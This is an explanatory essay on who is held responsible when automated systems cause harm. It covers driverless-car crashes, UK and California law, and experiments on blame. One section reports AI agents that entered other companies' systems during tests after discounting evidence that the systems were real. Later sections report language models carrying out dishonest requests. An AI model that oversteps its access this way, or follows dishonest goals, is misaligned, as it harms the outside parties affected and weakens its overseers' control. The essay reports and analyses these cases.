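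When a customer supervises the software, the customer usually answers for a crash. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, and killed two people. Autopilot steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He received probation in 2023. In August 2025, after another fatal Autopilot crash, a civil jury in Florida put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla, but ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

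### The safety driver in Tempe

In 2018 Uber was testing its own driving software in Tempe, Arizona, on modified Volvos. Each car had a safety driver, an employee who had to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. On the night of 18 March one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road away from any crossing.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed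 it to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The software identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and it seldom checked the videos that would have shown whether the remaining employee was watching the road. Its test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The Information later reported that an operations manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives days before Herzberg's death to warn that the cars were having too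 many accidents.

Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause of the Uber collision was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. The finding named the operator as the cause and treated the company's decisions as contributing factors, which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

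Prosecutors pursued Vasquez but not Uber. The local county attorney had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the case went to a neighbouring county. Its attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further explanation. The case then returned to the first county, where a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reports.

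No Uber executive is known to have been charged. The head of the self-driving unit, Eric Meyhofer, kept his job until Uber agreed to sell the unit in December 2020. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame. A driver who kills someone while looking at a phone can expect to be prosecuted in any car. But her job was to stay alert for hours while the software drove, which people are bad at, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching. A prosecutor might have had good reasons for deciding that nobody above her was criminally negligent, and publishing them would have been useful.

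### Cruise without a driver

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It had not detected her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had no safety driver to blame, so attention went to the company and what it told regulators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a videoconference with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration the morning after the crash. Cruise employees tried to show a video of the crash, but a technical fault kept the part showing the pedestrian being dragged from playing, and nobody described it. That afternoon, the company filed a written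 report that also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day but did not correct the omission, even in another report ten days later.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its response, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those first meetings with regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership and found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation.

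California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned on 19 November 2023, and nine other executives lost their jobs in December. Cruise also laid off about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2024). The fines were small by comparison. The federal road safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and the criminal case added $500,000. An investigator said the agreement in the criminal case held Cruise "and its employees accountable", though it included no charges against employees. Prosecutors had given the company credit for no longer employing those responsible.

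| | Tesla, Gardena, 2019 | Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Customer | Employee | Nobody |
| Harm | Two deaths | One death | Serious injury |
| Convicted | Customer | Employee | Nobody; the company admitted a charge but avoided trial |
| Chief executive | Stayed | Stayed | Resigned |

The table seems to show accountability shifting from operators to leaders as autonomy rises, and there is a plausible reason for such a shift. If a taxi driver injures somebody, the authorities can revoke that driver's licence and leave the other taxis on the road. Cruise had about 950 cars running the same software, so a fault in one was a reason to stop them all. Automation made the regulator's decision a much greater risk to the chief executive, but it did not make him any easier to convict.

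But three cases are too few to establish that. Driverless taxis were Cruise's whole business but only a side project at Uber, so Uber's chief executive could shut them down and still have a company to run. Vogt may also have resigned more because Cruise left out the dragging than because the car had no driver. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, he might have kept his job. The resignation didn't end his career, and within six months he had raised $150 million for a robotics start-up.

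### California's notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Waymo is a sister company of Google.

Parking fines were never hard to assign, because they go to the vehicle's owner. In San Francisco, Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and had to pay $957,008, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). That is about $115 per ticket, which a company of Waymo's size can treat as a routine operating expense.

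Since 1 July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" for moving violations by driverless cars. The rule is meant to "address the gap" in how the state handles these violations, a spokesman for its Department of Motor Vehicles told the Miami Herald. The notice goes to the company that runs the car, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. It carries no fine. The company must report details of the incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours for serious violations, according to Wheelfront. The department then investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

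Receiving a notice instead of a fine is less lenient for a company than for a human driver, because the company's permit is worth far more than any ticket. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". The order followed incidents in which Waymo's cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

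Although none of this names a person, a notice creates a dated record that the company knew about a particular kind of mistake. The 2026 rules also require companies to prepare a structured safety case before commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If a car later kills someone by repeating a mistake that officers had reported five times, a lawyer can ask who read the notices and who signed the safety case.

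### Who answers under the British Act

Britain set rules for driverless cars before putting them into general use. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to intervene. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

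Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person with general responsibility for keeping it up to that standard. The entity must have a good reputation and enough money, and its name goes on a public register. If the car can travel with nobody in a position to drive, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with any problems.

When the system is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. Suppose a woman is reading a report in an authorised car on the motorway when it swerves into a van. She hasn't committed dangerous or careless driving, even if the van's driver dies. She loses that protection if the car properly asked her to take over and the time to do so had run out, or if she tampered with the system so that it would work where it shouldn't. She remains responsible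 for insurance, tolls and her children's seat belts, and she has to be awake and fit to drive.

When an authorised car runs a red light, normally nobody has committed a crime. The government instead responds to broken traffic rules with civil and regulatory measures. It can order the entity to correct the problem or compensate other road users, fine it, or suspend the authorisation. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that relying only on criminal sanctions can be slow and expensive, with uncertain outcomes.

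The new crimes for these companies mostly concern information. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that regulators depend on what a company tells them about its cars, and that existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps. The Act therefore makes it an offence to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold safety-relevant information that the law requires.

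| Who | When they are guilty | Defence | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Its safety information was false, misleading or missing | It proves that it took all reasonable precautions | Unlimited fine |
| The nominated individual | The company committed the offence while they were responsible for the information | They prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions | Five years in prison |
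| A senior manager | They consented to the company's offence or connived in it | None needed unless the prosecution proves this | Five years in prison |
| Anyone | They destroyed or altered required information to keep the truth from the government | None specific to this offence | Five years in prison |

The maximum rises to 14 years if a car then kills or seriously injures someone in a kind of dangerous incident that accurate information would have shown to be more likely. It isn't clear that executives face this longer sentence. A nominated individual or conniving manager "also commits" the basic offence, which is the first element of the aggravated one. But the official notes describe the aggravated offence of giving false information as one the company commits.

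The nominated individual is in the hardest position. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the nominee knew about the false statement, and the nominee has to prove their own diligence, much as British bankers would have had to under the abandoned 2013 rule. But the company chooses whom to nominate, subject to that person's consent, and could choose a head of compliance several levels below the chief executive. A chief executive who isn't the nominee is liable only for consent or connivance, which is difficult to prove against someone who never saw the report. The Act could therefore create a new crumple zone in the compliance department. Regulations could reduce this danger by requiring the nominee to have real authority over testing.

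Cruise's report would fit the British offence well, because it left out that the car had dragged a person, which clearly affects how safe the car seems. The nominated individual would have to explain why they didn't learn what 100 colleagues knew. Vogt would be liable only if he had agreed to the omission or knowingly let it happen. The 14-year offence wouldn't apply to the woman's injuries, because they came before the false report. It could apply if the report had hidden the fault and a second car had then dragged somebody else.

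Under the Act, Uber's case would come out much as it did in Arizona. Vasquez would have no immunity, because immunity covers users of authorised cars that nobody needs to monitor, and she was there to monitor a prototype. The charge against her also didn't depend on anything Uber had told a regulator. A company that honestly reports poor test results and receives authorisation anyway hasn't committed the information offence if its car later kills someone. In that case, the transport secretary who authorised the car becomes one of the senior decision-makers, and the Act leaves that person to answer politically.

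Most of this has yet to take effect. The UK government must put its safety principles into effect before it can authorise any car, and it was still consulting on them in its *Automated vehicles* (2026). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Only a separate permit scheme for passenger services has started, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The government grants permits for services in London but needs the consent of the city's transport authority, as the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains.

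London's first robotaxi service did not use that route. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars, which run on software from the British company Wayve and are booked through Uber, have private-hire licences, so the law requires a human driver. Until that changes, the person most exposed to prosecution after a crash is the one in the driver's seat, as Vasquez was.

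### AI agents that left the test

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, such as writing software or managing accounts, without a person approving each step. In 2026 three of the largest developers acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems while staff were testing what the models could do.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test. In September, Google confirmed similar incidents involving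 three companies, according to The Indian Express.

People made several of the important decisions, including setting up the connection and letting the models act without approval for each step. Someone more senior presumably approved the testing programme. But the public accounts mostly describe what the models did. AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB, so the fullest investigation of Anthropic's incidents came from Anthropic. The company deserves credit for publishing it, because outsiders might otherwise have learned very little. However, a company investigating itself is unlikely to consider whether its chief executive should be replaced.

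As of early December 2026, no company, officer or engineer is publicly known to have faced a penalty or lawsuit over these incidents. Only a few months have passed, though, and Vasquez was charged two and a half years after the crash. The harm also seems to have been limited, so the affected companies have little reason to sue.

A criminal case would be difficult because, as with autonomous weapons, it would be hard to show that any person had the state of mind the law requires. The main American computer crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without authorisation, and its British counterpart requires them to know that they have no authorisation. A human tester who realised that a target was real and carried on would be at serious risk of conviction. Here the testers thought the targets were simulated. Anthropic found the model reckless for carrying on, but a court would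 not recognise it as having a state of mind.

Releasing a program that acts on its own has never been a complete defence. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell University student, crippled thousands of computers by releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. He said he hadn't meant to cause damage, but a jury convicted him, and an appeals court held in 1991 that the law required only that he intended the unauthorised access. He received three years' probation and a fine of about $10,000. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, whereas the testers in 2026 apparently did not want theirs to. That difference would protect them the first time. Anyone who repeated the test without checking the connection would find it much harder to claim an honest mistake, although carelessness alone still wouldn't prove intent.

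Reporting duties may not cover these incidents either. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its definition mostly requires death, injury or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so an incident in which a model enters a company's server during a test may well not count. The developer would pay any fine, not the executive who approved the test.

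### What AB 316 leaves to prove

Another California law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law defines AI broadly enough to cover driverless cars as well as agents.

That argument had little success even before AB 316. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal awarded about C$800 to a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. AB 316 rules out the argument in advance in California, where the sums may be much larger.

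The claimant must still prove everything else. Imagine that a wholesaler in Oakland assigns an AI agent to collect unpaid bills, and the agent gets into a customer's accounting system and deletes three years of records. If the customer sues for negligence, it must show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss through that failure. The customer will want to know what the agent had permission to do, whether anyone tested it and whether it had done something similar before, but the wholesaler holds most of that evidence.

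AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The wholesaler can't tell the jury that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable business would have foreseen what the agent did. The second argument is uncomfortably close to the first, and is more or less Matthias's responsibility gap in a form that a court will accept.

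This argument is weaker than it was in January 2026. Since then, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all acknowledged that their models entered systems they should have left alone, so a business that gives an agent wide access can hardly claim it couldn't have imagined this happening. These disclosures may help claimants more than AB 316 does, because they help show what a careful company should have known.

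The wholesaler could also blame the agent's developer, who would reply that the wholesaler gave the agent too much access. In California, the customer could still recover its financial losses despite this dispute. If both companies are at fault, the customer can generally collect the full amount from either one, leaving the companies to settle their shares between themselves. Shared responsibility is less of an obstacle to awarding compensation than to deciding whom to punish.

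AB 316 adds little to the personal liability of the wholesaler's chief executive. California holds company officers liable for wrongs they direct, authorise or take part in, not simply for holding the post. If she had rejected a written request to make the agent ask permission before changing a customer's files, the customer would have a case against her. Shareholders could sue her for breaching her duty of oversight, but if the wholesaler is a Delaware company, they would have to prove bad faith. If she had only approved "AI for collections" in a budget and never asked what the agent could access, she would probably pay nothing.

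## Experiments on whom people blame when a machine errs

A leader who is not legally liable for a mistake can still lose her job if customers, shareholders or voters blame her for it. Researchers study blame with vignettes, which are short invented stories about something going wrong. They randomly assign participants to read versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or an AI system made the mistake. If readers of one version blame someone more, that detail probably caused the difference.

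The findings seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers ask participants about different parties, such as a loan officer, a government department, a software company or a judge. Researchers have hardly ever asked about the person who approved the system's use.

### A bank employee with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Each participant read about a team that assessed loan applications at a bank, made up of either two employees or one employee and an AI system. An audit then held the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, and nothing in the story suggested which member had made it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100.

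In every experiment, participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. Among 602 people who judged an employee they had read about, the average rating was about 65 with an AI teammate and between 51 and 54 with a human one. It made little difference whether the team had falsified customers' finances or just mixed up file numbers. Participants who imagined themselves as the employee also took more responsibility when working with an AI, although they could easily have blamed the software. The gap was 7 points in one experiment and about 10 in two others.

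Psychologists often measure such gaps with d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here d ranged from 0.24 to 0.71.

The researchers attribute the gap to people seeing software as working within limits that others have set, and the employee as the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. Participants rated the employee as much freer to act than the AI, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the gap. Whether the AI seemed to have a mind accounted for none of it. But the researchers measured how free the teammates seemed without varying it, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap.

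The gap is poor evidence that blame concentrates on the nearest human, although it resembles the pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Participants could not blame the manager who had paired the employee with the software, or the supplier who had sold it. A score near 50 is the obvious answer when both teammates are employees of equal standing, so participants only had to think that a person is somewhat more responsible than a program to produce the gap. Given a slider for the bank's chief executive, participants might have blamed both teammates less.

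### Public bodies in China and the Netherlands

Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about errors by government authorities. Participants blamed the authorities less when an AI had made the decision, or an official had made it with an AI's help, than when an official had decided alone. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest support for diffusion, and it suggests that a government can gain some protection from blame even when a person formally makes the decision.

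*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) compared discrimination by an algorithm with discrimination by a human in a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people. Participants did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm was at fault.

But they assigned more responsibility to an organisation that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that had got it from outside. This suggests the public would hold Michigan's unemployment agency, which hired contractors to build MiDAS, less responsible than the Dutch tax service, which used its own risk model. A minister who worries about blame therefore has a reason to buy software, even if the department could build something safer. The public's leniency seems misplaced, because the buyer still chooses the supplier, writes the specification and decides whether to keep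 using the product.

A government that gets less blame won't necessarily face fewer lawsuits. In an American survey experiment on employment and unemployment decisions, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, 2023) found that people judged algorithms more harshly than humans for identical decisions. Respondents were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over an algorithm's decision.

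### A judge who takes advice

Legal scholars have worried that algorithms give officials political cover, because an official who follows the algorithm can blame it for a mistake, while one who overrides it has to explain why. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this on 2,765 Americans in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. In their story, a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decides alone, or follows or rejects advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

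Participants blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm slightly more than a judge who had decided alone, by 9% of the scale. For a judge who had rejected it, the increase was about 6%. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. All the differences were small, and none were statistically significant in a follow-up with 1,423 people.

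In the follow-up, some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected the duty to use their own judgment, and one pointed out that judges "hold the office". This may explain why following the algorithm doesn't protect the judge from blame, but Ozer and colleagues treat the explanation cautiously because it depends on fragile statistics.

A judge is much more senior than a loan officer, but this judge decided one case after considering one person. A minister who approves a benefits system never sees the individual cases, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the public would be more or less forgiving of that.

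### Paying to punish

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an experiment in which punishing someone cost real money, unlike blaming someone in a survey. Decision-makers chose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while giving £1.60 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that encouraged one of the two choices. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent.

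Participants spent an average of 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, and 4.3 if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice. The advice reduced the average fine from about 65p to 52p. The average spent was nearly the same whether the advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a person (4.35). Decision-makers who had ignored advice to be generous were punished most, at about 6 points.

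The participants also rated selfish decision-makers who had followed an AI as more responsible than those who had followed a person, but they did not fine them more. This is a reason for caution about every experiment that only asks for opinions, because a leader is unlikely to care much about a slightly higher responsibility rating if nobody acts on it.

### Vague instructions and careless developers

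The experiments so far compare a machine with a person. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, instead varied what the user told the machine. In most of the stories, an AI hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user told it only to make money, and the AI chose the method. In a third, the AI chose both the goal and the method. About 160 people took part in this experiment, each reading one version.

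| What the AI decided | Blame for the user (0–100) | Blame for the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The method | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Most of the change came when the user stopped specifying the method. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made almost no further difference. When the roles were swapped, a person who hacked accounts on an AI's explicit orders scored 87, while the AI that gave the orders scored 57. This suggests that people will not readily excuse an operator for following a machine's instructions.

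Another of their experiments added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses in both versions and judged a developer who had ignored the test results about the same as one who had never run the tests. Delaware's bad-faith standard for directors, by contrast, treats knowing disregard and carelessness very differently.

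When the developer was added, participants also blamed the user less, but they blamed the AI about as much as before. Blame seemed to shift between the humans in the story more than between the humans and the AI.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked whether a system that explains its decisions makes it easier to blame people. In three studies with 1,153 participants, simple explanations had no effect on blame for the AI, its developer or its user unless they showed that the system had discriminated, for example by race or gender. Those explanations increased blame for developers and users but not for the AI. The kind of explanation accounted for about 7% of the variation in blame for the developer, a moderate effect.

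### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Blaming the AI creates a practical problem in a lawsuit, because software can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases about harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business records. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% of them gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI that had deleted a business's data and none to the company that had deployed it, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

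The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again without it. Three jurors had started with exactly the same division in the manuscript case, but they moved the AI's share to different people:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
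| One scaled up everybody's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One blamed the victim and user more | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss is $100,000 and each party pays only its own share, the company owes $55,000 under the second row and $30,000 under the last. The last juror reduced the company's share even though the researchers had just ruled out blaming its product.

Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 moved at least part of it to the victim or the user. In 26, the victim and user ended up with more fault than they would have if the juror had scaled up everyone's share by the same proportion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect everything they are owed from any one party that used or deployed generative AI carelessly. Under that rule, the victim in the last row could recover $75,000 from the company, even if the user had no money.

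This diffusion of blame benefits the deploying company financially. It is less clear whether it benefits the company's executives, since they would rarely have paid the damages themselves.

### Generals and drone operators

In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh described an early experiment testing whether Americans would excuse political and military leaders if an autonomous weapon failed in its mission or killed civilians. Participants still held the leaders responsible, and also assigned some responsibility to the people who had designed and programmed the weapon.

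The closest successor to Walsh's study is about drone operators, who are much more junior than leaders. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on how Americans view military AI. When a mistake killed civilians, participants blamed the drone operator less as the machine's autonomy rose. They could have blamed the commanders or the manufacturer more instead, or nobody. Repeating Walsh's questions with a system like Maven would be fairly cheap, and it would reveal more about leaders than another experiment on operators.

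### Why the results conflict

| Whom participants judged | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A bank employee | An AI teammate with a human one | More responsibility with the AI |
| Chinese authorities | AI or AI-assisted errors with human errors | Less blame with AI |
| Dutch public organisations | Discrimination by an algorithm with discrimination by a human | No lower standard |
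| An American judge | An algorithm's advice with other advice or none | Little or no change |
| A selfish decision-maker | An AI's advice with a person's | Same punishment |
| A drone operator | More machine autonomy with less | Less blame with more autonomy |
| Political and military leaders | Autonomous weapons with other weapons | Still responsible |

The results for the bank employee and the drone operator are consistent if people blame whoever seemed free to choose. The employee could have questioned the AI, while the operator of a highly autonomous drone had less to do with the attack. But it may be hard to change how free people think a machine is. *Blaming Humans and Machines* also tried to make an AI seem more autonomous, but dropped the comparison because participants' impressions hardly changed. A company that describes its product as autonomous may therefore not be blamed any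 less.

How researchers measure blame also affects the results. Participants who used Nyilasy's slider or served on the mock jury had to divide responsibility, so blaming the machine more meant blaming a person less. Ozer's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone heavily. A court that divides damages by percentage works like the mock jury, but voters can want a minister to resign without blaming the supplier any less.

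The Chinese and Dutch experiments differ in both country and type of harm, so we can't tell which explains their opposite results. People may see an administrative error as a technical fault and discrimination as something an organisation should have prevented. Chinese respondents may also be more comfortable with automation. In the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a survey experiment in four countries, they supported autonomous weapons more than Americans, Brazilians and Germans did, though people can support a weapon without forgiving its failures. Chinese citizens may also hesitate to criticise their government in a survey, although this should have affected both groups in Tao's experiment. The Dutch participants may have had the childcare benefits affair in mind.

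The choice of comparison can also change the conclusion. Ozer and colleagues compared a judge who used an algorithm with one who decided alone and one advised by a probation officer, and found that both kinds of advice attracted blame. Without the probation officer, they might have attributed the blame to algorithms in particular.

### From a survey to an inquiry

Participants in these experiments read a vignette that states what happened, for example that a developer ignored its own tests. Inquiries spend years trying to establish such facts. In the Robodebt case, it took a royal commission and an anti-corruption investigation to establish who had known about the legal warning, and several of the answers are still in dispute. A leader's best protection is often that damaging documents never reach the people judging, and these experiments don't test that situation.

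Courts also apply rules that survey participants can ignore. A participant may blame a minister heavily, but a prosecutor has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and the minister may be immune. The mock jurors filled in an online form without hearing lawyers for both sides or arguing with each other, as real jurors do.

Even sincere public anger may not lead to a sanction. Ozer and colleagues found no effect on whether participants would vote for the judge, though reading a single paragraph about a stranger may be a poor test of that. Rutte's voters had heard about the benefits affair for months and still returned him to office. The experiments are a better guide to how jurors and voters first think about a case than to its outcome.

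### Telling a machine to make money

Leaders may act as though AI protects them from blame even if it doesn't. Ozer and colleagues describe Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. Albright suggests that the judges expected to be blamed less for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. If so, they were relying on protection that the public, at least in Ozer's experiment, doesn't give them.

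Managers may see this differently. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. This preference makes sense because a human adviser can be fired for bad advice.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) found that people often blamed a car's software about as much as a human driver in the same role. It warned that drivers might therefore learn not to correct the software's mistakes, so that the machine is blamed for a crash. An executive who avoids asking what an AI agent can access would be doing something similar.

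The most direct evidence on how people behave when they delegate comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., Nature, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules, such as which number to report after rolling a two. When they only had to set the machine's goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

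All the participants could work out that a machine told to maximise profit would lie about the dice, but setting a goal meant they didn't have to write down the lie. Leib and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the work, attribute the difference to ambiguity, which people can use to justify what they are doing.

The participants were ordinary people playing for small sums, whereas a chief executive has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect. But she also has sales targets, and she gives most of her instructions as goals. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that people would blame her less for this, since blame for the user fell from 87 to 50 when the user specified only the goal. But the request in their story was innocent, and their participants might have been harsher if they had known that the user expected the AI to break the law.

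A vague goal would also leave a prosecutor with less evidence. Michael Coscia went to prison partly because he had given his programmer detailed instructions for cancelling orders. If he had told an AI agent to make as much money as possible from copper futures, and it had discovered spoofing by itself, those instructions would not exist.

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, large language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest requests. Safeguards reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it, and a specific ban on cheating in the task worked better than general reminders about ethics. A leader can add such a ban to the instructions in one sentence, and if she leaves it out after a warning, an investigator can ask her why.
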